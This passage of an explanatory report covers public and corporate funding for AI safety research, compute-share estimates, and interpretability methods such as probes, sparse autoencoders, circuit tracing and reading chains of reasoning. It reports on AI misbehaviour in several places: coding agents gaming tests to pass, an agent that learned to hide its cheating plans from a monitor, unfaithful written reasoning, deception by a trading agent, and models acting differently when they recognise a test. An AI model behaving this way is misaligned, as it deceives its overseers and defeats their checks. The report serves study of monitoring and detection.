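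The Trump administration dropped "safety" from CAISI's name, but in 2026 it asked to raise the center's budget to two and a half times its current level and create 34 new posts for NIST's AI work. Members of Congress also pressed for full funding in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), arguing that NIST's work on interpretability, testing and security helps the United States keep its lead in AI.

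Under the same request, the budget of NIST, which houses CAISI, would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two thirds of that drop is $663 million that Congress had added to the 2026 budget for one-off local projects. Without those projects, the cut is from $1,184 million to $854 million, or 28 per cent. NIST's programmes on quantum technology and biotechnology would shrink while its work on AI grew. A year earlier, as MeriTalk reported, the administration had asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, partly on the grounds that the agency had funded a "radical climate agenda" in school and college curricula, but House appropriators rejected the cut.

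The cuts proposed for the NSF could matter more for safety research than the increase at CAISI. The administration requested $4.0 billion for the foundation, $4.8 billion less than in 2026. That reduction is about 280 times CAISI's proposed gain, so universities would lose more safety funding than CAISI would gain even if safety research made up only 0.4 per cent of the lost grants. The House has proposed a smaller cut of 20 per cent, to $7.0 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, which lobbies for social science funding.

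Britain's increase followed a summer of AI security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Hürriyet Daily News describes growing pressure on governments to respond. The Treasury explained the increase in more general terms, saying that the money would keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, and that the economy would benefit from AI only if infrastructure and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats.

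### Arguments for and against public funding

Government institutes don't sell AI models, so they don't have the conflict of interest that labs have when testing their own. A lab decides how hard to look for problems and how much to publish, and a bad result could delay a release worth billions. Government testers can also work with classified information, which matters for some of the worst risks. For example, a tester can't judge whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work without knowing what does, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

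Public bodies can also release their work for free. The British institute publishes a report on trends in frontier AI, and Inspect, its software for running evaluations, is open source, so a university or a rival government can use it. A company has less reason to share its work, especially if a tool would help its competitors.

Government programmes can be only partly independent of AI companies. OpenAI helps to pay for the Alignment Project, although the grants go to outside researchers and not to the team that tests OpenAI's models. The new biosecurity laboratory will cost the public £100 million and receive up to £200 million in credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to stay at the agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest"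 in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The state institute also relies on agreements with the companies for access to their models, so a larger budget wouldn't guarantee that it could test everything it wanted to.

Public money does not always bring openness. In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the Commons Business and Trade Committee complains that the AI Security Institute took almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

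Critics of public funding object first that it is slow. The American financial year 2026 began in October 2025, but congressional leaders were still presenting the agreed budget for NIST in January. In April 2026, the administration asked Congress to fund a larger CAISI in the financial year starting that October. By comparison, Coefficient Giving approved its first funding for the mathematicians' institute in twelve days.

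Pay is another difficulty, because frontier labs can offer experienced researchers several times what a civil servant earns, plus shares that may make them rich. The British institute has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, but the pay gap makes each additional expert harder to hire and may affect who stays.

Political reversals are the hardest risk to plan for. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lasted from February 2023 to summer 2026, although the Institute for Government, a think tank, had considered its creation a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* describes the move as part of an effort to put AI strategy at the centre of government. The institute now sits in a more powerful department,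 alongside a new taskforce whose job is to realise AI's benefits for growth and public services.

Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, thought the upheaval would take a year to settle. He said in a debate that "12 months is an eternity in AI" (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). By October the institute had gained £120 million, but nobody has published an estimate of how much work the move delayed.

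## How much do AI companies spend on safety, and how does the total compare with capability spending?

Frontier labs may well spend more on AI safety research than all foundations and governments combined, but they don't report that spending separately. The best public evidence is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. At the company's rate of spending that summer, 6 per cent would come to more than $1 billion a year. Ratios that compare capability spending with grants alone omit the labs' own safety spending, so they overstate the gap, sometimes enormously.

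### What the labs disclose

Anthropic had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators before it could sell shares to the public. The filing gives outsiders an unusually detailed view of a frontier lab's finances. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports this expense for the first half of 2026, when the company's revenue was $16.286 billion. The expense covers everything from answering customers' questions to training the next model.

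In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses the filing's financial statements to estimate that paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 per cent and then at least 73 per cent, went on research, model development, the company's internal use and free users. If the 73 per cent figure applies to the whole $8.945 billion, these other uses cost at least $6.5 billion in six months.

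That $6.5 billion includes Anthropic's safety work, but the bound doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on it. The rise from 62 to 73 per cent doesn't show this either, because doubling safety research, training a bigger model or giving away more free use could each have produced it.

The lack of detail is partly due to how Anthropic manages its compute. The filing describes "a single, fungible pool" that the company moves between research, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans and assesses this pool as a total instead of job by job. The same chip might run a customer's coding agent in the afternoon and a safety experiment at night. To produce a safety budget, the company would have to record what each job was for.

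Estimates for other labs don't separate safety from capability spending either. Gan cites Epoch AI's estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 per cent of Anthropic's in 2025.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty doesn't require it to spend a set amount on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business.

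Gan cites a contrary passage, in which Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays can be expensive without being recorded as spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $626 million a week. If delaying a model by a week lost the company 5 per cent of that, the delay would cost about $31 million. A competitor that released its model on time and spent an extra $10 million on safety research would appear to spend more on safety in a table of budgets.

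Outside scorecards can't supply the missing spending figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025) grades AI companies partly from their answers to a questionnaire, which it plans to publish, so it asks them to leave out confidential information. The grades can show which companies have published a safety policy or let outsiders test their models, but a company that considers its safety budget confidential can omit it from its answers.

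Voluntary agreements have not so far required safety budgets. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors to assess their controls and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord does not specify how much compute should go to safety research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system that would produce the missing numbers, though it is mainly meant to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log all its computing jobs, recording the hours of chip time, the person responsible, and the code and data. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability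 projects, and an outside auditor would check them.

Dean and Larsen admit that a company could cheat the basic version, for example by running experiments on another firm's computers or labelling capability research as something else. They think stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent, which may be good enough to detect a slowdown. But if that is 6 per cent of all compute, the error would exceed Anthropic's entire safety share.

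### Anthropic's 6 per cent in dollars

That share comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. The compute estimate covers 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If safety takes 6 per cent of research compute, other research takes 94 per cent, or about 16 times as much.

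*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If research takes between half and three quarters of that, the range of Epoch's estimates for OpenAI, research compute would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year, and the 6 per cent share would be roughly $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion.

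One company's safety compute could therefore cost about as much as the roughly $1.8 billion that philanthropic funders expected to give the whole field in 2026. A good deal of that money was for things other than research.

The 6 per cent estimate is shaky because, as Gan points out, it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run that week would have lowered safety's share, and testing before a release would have raised it. The company also decided what to count as safety work, so the figure can't be assigned to either the narrow or the broad definition. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like these, which would help with some of these problems.

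But the estimate leaves out salaries. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's warning against treating safety's share of compute as its share of total effort.

Outsiders used to estimate company spending from staff numbers. One such estimate, from around 2023, was that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on safety. The figure for Anthropic was $6 million to $24 million, based on an assumed 10 to 40 safety staff costing about $600,000 each, including overheads.

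An estimate based on compute gives a similar amount for the same year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. If 60 per cent of that went to research, and 6 per cent of the research compute went to safety, safety compute cost about $16 million. The company's rate of compute spending has since grown about ninetyfold, so an old estimate of what companies spend on safety could now be wrong by a factor of 50 or more, even if it was reasonable at the time.

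Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent cannot be assumed to hold for other labs. The company presents itself as unusually committed to safety, and it chose to publish the number. A lab with a much lower share would have less reason to disclose it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI made a far larger promise. Over the next four years, it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

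The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI already had, so it was smaller than it sounded. If the company had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and tripled it every year, which is the rate at which You estimates its compute spending has grown, it would have 300 units in the second year, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. If the team had 20 units throughout, its share would fall from 20 per cent to 6.7, then 2.2, then 0.7, and it would get 2 per cent of the total over the four years. The wording could also mean that the team would receive 20 units spread over the whole period, or 0.5 per cent of the total.

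The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Citing people who knew about the team's work, Fortune magazine reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never delivered the 20 per cent.

OpenAI's other teams continued to do safety research, so we can't infer the company's total safety spending from its failure to keep the pledge. The failure does show that an unaudited percentage is poor evidence of what a company will spend. For outsiders to be able to check the pledge, OpenAI would have had to state how many chip-hours the team would get and by what date.

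### Grants to outside researchers

Company grants are easier to count because the companies announce them. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund, mainly for new ways of testing models and attacking them to find weaknesses. In December OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, students and nonprofits, on topics including interpretability and how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. OpenAI has since also contributed to the British-led Alignment Project.

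These grants can matter a great deal to a university group, but they are very small compared with what the companies spend. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $10 million on compute roughly every two hours.

Some grants come as credits for the company's own services. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its service for customising models. The AI company had recently released two models that anyone could download and modify. It wants researchers to test, for example, whether safeguards can survive when a user retrains a model to remove them, and Tinker is well suited to that kind of experiment.

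Computing credits can inflate a spending total. If a company spends $25,000 to provide computing that it sells for $50,000, a $50,000 grant of credits costs the company only $25,000. The researcher also can't use the credits to hire an assistant. An analyst who wants to know what companies give up should count $25,000, while one who wants to know what researchers receive might count close to $50,000.

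### Work that serves both safety and products

Much safety work also improves products, which is a bigger problem for any total. Thinking Machines Lab's list of topics includes reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that its broken program passes. Safety researchers worry about this because a more capable system could deceive its overseers in the same way, and customers hate it because they end up with broken programs.

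Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is another example. IT之家 reports that a live system checks what the agents are about to do, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. The monitoring could stop an agent from attacking somebody else's network, but it could also stop one from deleting Anthropic's own files, which the company would pay to prevent even if it didn't care about the public. Developing a monitor is research, but running it every day is closer to a security expense.

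Classifying research that improves both safety and capability as one or the other can greatly change the ratio of capability to safety spending. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on research that only improves capability, $4 million on research that only improves safety and $16 million on research that does both. If the $16 million counts as capability research, the ratio is 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. If it counts as safety research, the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Splitting it evenly gives about 7 to 1.

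People who want to slow AI development have a good reason to choose the first method. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, since companies would have an incentive to rename their projects. They also consider counting everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be simple and hard to cheat, but reject the idea partly because it would leave companies no compute for improving safety.

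Their rule makes sense for a speed limit, but it would understate the amount of safety research. A lab's own labels could overstate it, since a project that advances both safety and capabilities looks better when labeled as safety.

Whether to count research that serves both safety and commercial goals depends on the purpose of the ratio. Research that makes a model less deceptive reduces harm even if it also attracts customers, so a total meant to capture all safety work should include it. An estimate of how much companies spend on safety beyond what their commercial interests require should exclude whatever they would have paid for anyway.

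### How far the ratio moves

The total for safety spending in 2025 depends on these choices. The low total, $157 million, counts only Coefficient Giving's funding for technical research, under the narrow definition.

The high total, about $2.4 billion, is the sum of three amounts. Philanthropic funders gave or committed about $495 million, not all of it for research. The British and American government institutes had about $100 million between them. For the companies, the example assumes that frontier labs spent $30 billion on research and that each devoted 6 per cent of its spending to safety, as Anthropic later did with its compute, which adds $1.8 billion. The estimate is generous and mixes definitions of safety.

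The table compares both totals with three measures of AI spending. These are round figures, roughly right for 2025, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Measure of AI spending | Amount | Ratio to low safety total ($157 million) | Ratio to high safety total ($2.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies | $400 billion | 2,500 to 1 | 170 to 1 |
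| Private investment in AI companies | $200 billion | 1,300 to 1 | 83 to 1 |
| Frontier labs' research spending | $30 billion | 190 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |

The highest ratio is about 200 times the lowest, although all six describe the same year.

Capital expenditure goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them. It is a fair measure of how much the industry is investing in AI, but a poor measure of spending on capability research, because companies will use many of the chips only to serve customers and some to run safety experiments, and a building counted in this year's total may last for decades.

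Private investment is a flawed measure for a different reason, since companies may not have spent the money yet. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Counting the full $141 billion as capability spending would overstate what the company had used up so far by a factor of about 14, before allowing for its revenue. The first two measures also overlap. An investor gives money to a lab, the lab rents computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company uses the rent to build another data centre, so adding the measures would count some dollars twice.

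The fairest comparison is with the labs' research spending, because both figures then cover research. That spending is also the hardest of the three to measure, for the same reasons the labs' safety budgets are hard to measure.

People often quote a ratio of 10,000 to 1 without showing how it was calculated, and its origin is unclear. With capital expenditure of $400 billion, the ratio implies safety spending of only $40 million. Coefficient's technical grants came to $46 million in 2024, which would make the ratio about 8,700 to 1. The quoted figure could therefore come from comparing everything the big technology companies spend on construction and equipment with one funder's research grants from the year before.

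The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is wrong as a comparison of capability research with safety research. If safety spending is $2.4 billion, the high total, that ratio would require $24 trillion of capability spending, most of what the US economy produces in a year. Even with the low total for safety, the ratio of capability research to safety research is only 190 to 1.

The trend is a little easier to establish than the level. Coefficient's giving is on course to nearly triple in 2026, but Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling, so the ratio of lab compute to foundation grants can keep rising even during the field's biggest funding boom. Inside a lab, safety compute grows as fast as total compute if its share stays fixed, so a regular series of numbers like Anthropic's 6 per cent is more useful than any single total, provided that the company doesn't change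 what it counts.

### Counting people

Headcounts avoid the problem of valuing chips and credits. A 2025 count often cited in the field found about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety, around 600 of them in technical research and the rest in policy, communication and other roles.

The ratio of people also depends on which group is compared with the 600 technical safety researchers. If the frontier labs employ 10,000 researchers and engineers, there are about 17 of them for each technical safety researcher. If 300,000 people around the world publish research on AI, the ratio is 500 to 1. The 10,000 and 300,000 are assumptions for illustration. A comparison with lab staff suits a claim about the race to build frontier models, and a comparison with everyone who publishes suits a claim about what AI researchers in general choose to study.

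The most serious objection to the count of 1,100 is that it misses people who work on safety without belonging to an organisation known for it. ETO's broad count of 45,000 articles averages 7,500 a year, so if only 600 people did all the research, each would have to write more than 12 a year. Most of those articles must come from academics who work on reliability, bias or robustness and don't think of themselves as part of the AI safety field. The count is a reasonable rough size for the community that works on advanced AI, but it doesn't show that only 1,100 people in the world work on making AI safe.

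Staff numbers within companies are less certain still, and they shift as people change employers. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving for METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and says competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. The move reduces Anthropic's safety staff by one but doesn't change the size of the field.

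AI is making headcount a less reliable measure of research effort. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, IT之家 reports. At that level, people mostly set the direction and supervise. If safety research follows a similar path, 600 people in 2027 could run far more experiments than 600 people in 2025, and the amount of compute they have will matter more than it used to.

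### Counting papers

The gap between safety and other AI work is smallest when measured by research papers. Bengio, Hinton and other scientists wrote in *Science* in 2024 that an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, or 32 to 99 other papers for each one on safety. ETO's estimate is about 2 per cent, or 49 to 1.

Newer counts are higher, partly because they draw on different sources. Silva's figure of 6.4 per cent for leading conferences in 2025 is a ratio of about 15 to 1, and the 12.5 per cent in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is 7 to 1. Silva's data are the best evidence of growth because Silva applies one definition to the same ten conferences every year. The figure of 1 to 3 per cent is probably out of date for leading AI research.

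The labs' publications are an imperfect substitute for their missing budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI published between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. A Google language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounded each safety probability to 0 or 1 and fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of its publications changed over time.

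Titles are weak evidence of what a post is about, and rounding makes the results less reliable, because a post that the model considers 55 per cent likely to be about safety counts in full and one at 45 per cent doesn't count towards the safety total. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one can change that year's share by 17 percentage points. The analysis includes a warning to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two companies, since DeepMind's figures come from a list of papers rather than a blog.

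Even a perfect classifier would miss the capability results that labs keep private. Labs also have good reason to publicise safety work, because it may reassure customers and regulators. Safety work therefore probably makes up a larger share of their papers than of their research.

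## What can researchers learn about a model's decisions, and how much is spent on it?

Researchers can often tell whether a particular property, such as dishonesty, shows up in a model's internal activity, and for some short prompts they can trace part of the computation that leads to the answer. They can't yet explain an arbitrarily chosen decision by a frontier model. A rough estimate of spending on this work in 2026 is $140 million to $730 million, but nobody has a reliable total. The range is wide mainly because the labs don't say how much computing power their interpretability teams use.

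Most of the methods work on activations, the numbers a model's units produce while it processes a text. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with every input, so they contain whatever the model has computed about a particular question or loan application.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements through the model and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then uses a standard procedure to fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones, and tests the probe on statements that weren't used to fit it.

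Suppose a layer has only two units. The first unit's activation is t + s, where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s depends on something irrelevant, such as the statement's length. The second unit's activation is s. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, which leaves t. Someone inspecting this probe might wrongly conclude that the second unit helps to represent truth, when the probe uses it only to cancel out s.

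*StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of online notes, points out that the best direction for reading a property usually differs from the direction in which the model represents it. The difference matters for steering, which means adding something to the activations to change what the model does. In the example, steering towards truth means raising the first unit alone. A researcher could find that direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

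Probes can work very well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built one for a 70-billion-weight open model from Meta and tested it on scenarios such as a trading agent that hides its insider dealing. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

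Even so, reviewers could get more false alarms than they can handle. If 100 in every million responses are deceptive, this probe will catch at least 95 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Developers could reduce the false alarms by using the probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and passing what it flags to a slower, more accurate checker. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, recommends this combination for detecting attempts at cyberattacks, and the company has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Earlier probe designs had often failed on long inputs after training on short ones.

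Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. But a probe finds a correlation, so the model may carry information about a property without using it in its decision. Somebody also has to choose the property in advance. A bank could probe its lending model for ethnicity, but it wouldn't learn about a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

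### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid the second limit by deriving the list of concepts from the model's own activity. Researchers wanted such a tool because single units often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than units stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many units.

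A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Call the activations x. The autoencoder gives each pattern i a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive, and adds up the patterns in those proportions to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the patterns and the rule for choosing strengths so as to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

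The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the patterns in use. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

For example, suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the list holds three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two patterns, or with a strength of 5 on the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first two patterns and 0.5 for the third, so training favours the third. Reducing its strength to 4.95 lowers the total of error and penalty from 0.5 to 0.4975, because the penalty falls to 0.495 while the error rises only to 0.0025. The penalty therefore leads to a simpler description, but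 the rebuilt activations, (2.97, 3.96), are slightly too small.

Researchers call each pattern a feature, and they name it by looking at the texts that activate it most. If the third pattern is strong in passages about unpaid loans, they might label it "debt". The label is a guess, often generated by another language model.

In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. When the researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the researchers had found about 3 per cent of them.

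The parts of a model's activations that an autoencoder misses can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq argued that papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, where a drop in a good model's performance looks no worse than an equal drop in a bad one's.

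In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind then tested whether autoencoders help with the practical job of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2, an open model. The team trained some detectors on the raw activations and others on a handful of autoencoder features, then tested both on unfamiliar data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The detectors trained on raw activations were nearly perfect. Those trained on features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, which was disappointing because features were supposed to capture the general idea of harm. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

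This test covered only one kind of task, which put autoencoders at a disadvantage because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding things nobody expected. But it was a fair test of the hope that features would be a better basis for safety tools than raw activations.

### Tracing a circuit from input to output

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. Anthropic published a method for this in March 2025, in *Circuit Tracing*, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and applied it to its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The work goes roughly as follows:

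1. Train transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate the calculation a layer performs, so that the calculation passes through labelled features.
2. Run a prompt through this substitute model, and add a correction wherever it departs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer, and draw the results as a graph.
4. Remove the weak links and group features with similar meanings.
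5. Alter those features in the original model, and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The team gave the model the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce the answer. The model had therefore identified Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down. The graph also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin.

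The graph alone could have been plausible but wrong, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the model's features. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

It is also one of the easiest cases. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. Without the corrections in step 2, the substitute model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model used information from one earlier word and not another. It took a person several hours to understand how the model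 handled a prompt of a few dozen words. A coding agent may process hundreds of thousands of words before it does something that an investigator wants to explain.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Frontier models now usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Reading that reasoning seems to be a much cheaper way to study their decisions, but it works only if the text reflects the process that produced the answer.

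The circuit-tracing team found a case where a model's explanation of how it reached an answer didn't match how it had actually done so. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned this explanation from human text, separately from learning the method it used.

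Larger tests plant an influence on the model's answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead argued for A from the content of the question.

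Anthropic used the same idea with models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. They kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The results show that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, this is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. The test can't measure how often reasoning misleads in ordinary use, since most questions don't come with planted hints.

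A model's written reasoning is more revealing when the task is too hard to do without it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a coding agent that sometimes cheated by rigging the tests its programs had to pass. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. When the researchers penalised the agent in training for writing about cheating, it learned to stop mentioning its plans but went on cheating. A lab that wants to keep this evidence therefore has to avoid training on the reasoning, even when that training would make the model look better behaved.

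| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether activations carry a chosen property | The model may not use that property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which recurring patterns are active | Loses part of the activity; labels are guesses |
| Circuit tracing | Part of the route to one answer | Works on a minority of short prompts |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | Can omit what changed the answer |

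### The results of 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable without an autoencoder. He argued that the field had misread its early evidence, some of which he had helped to discover. The best-known piece of that evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

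Cammarata thinks that in many such cases a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things too. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. As he acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before he ignores it.

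Other researchers disagree about how much this changes. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent could both be right, because Cammarata is mostly counting neurons that have a sensible label, while Hilton is talking about how the parts work together. Similarly, a person could know what every word in a language means and still be unable to follow a legal argument in it.

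Partial labelling also makes a whole decision harder to understand than a single neuron. If a decision depends on 20 neurons and a researcher has a 90 per cent chance of understanding each, independently of the others, the chance of understanding all 20 is 12 per cent. Decisions in a large model probably depend on many more. Still, if Cammarata is right, the field has a much better starting point than it had a year ago, because researchers can study the network directly instead of through an imperfect copy, and AI agents can run thousands of experiments.

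Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes how the company halved a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, by using the model's internal activity to guide further training. Goodfire also found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. In September, Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit lab that publishes its training materials, described how Goodfire had used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour after preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse responses. Anthropic announced in July that it had found a "J-space", a hidden part of its models' activity that influences their reasoning.

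These results are useful, but none fully explains why a model made a particular decision. Goodfire could halve hallucinations without being able to explain any particular one, just as a drug can lower blood pressure before anyone knows what raised it. A model trained to satisfy an internal detector might also learn to evade it, so developers need separate checks that they don't use in training.

In late 2026, an investigator can find clues to why a frontier model made an ordinary decision. A probe may show that the model represented some piece of information, and an experiment may show that changing that information changes the result. Neither can rule out other causes. This is a particular problem where the law requires companies to explain decisions, and where a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

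### Who pays for interpretability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had interpretability teams, but none publishes a budget for this work. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many are students or academics, who cost far less than staff at a frontier lab.

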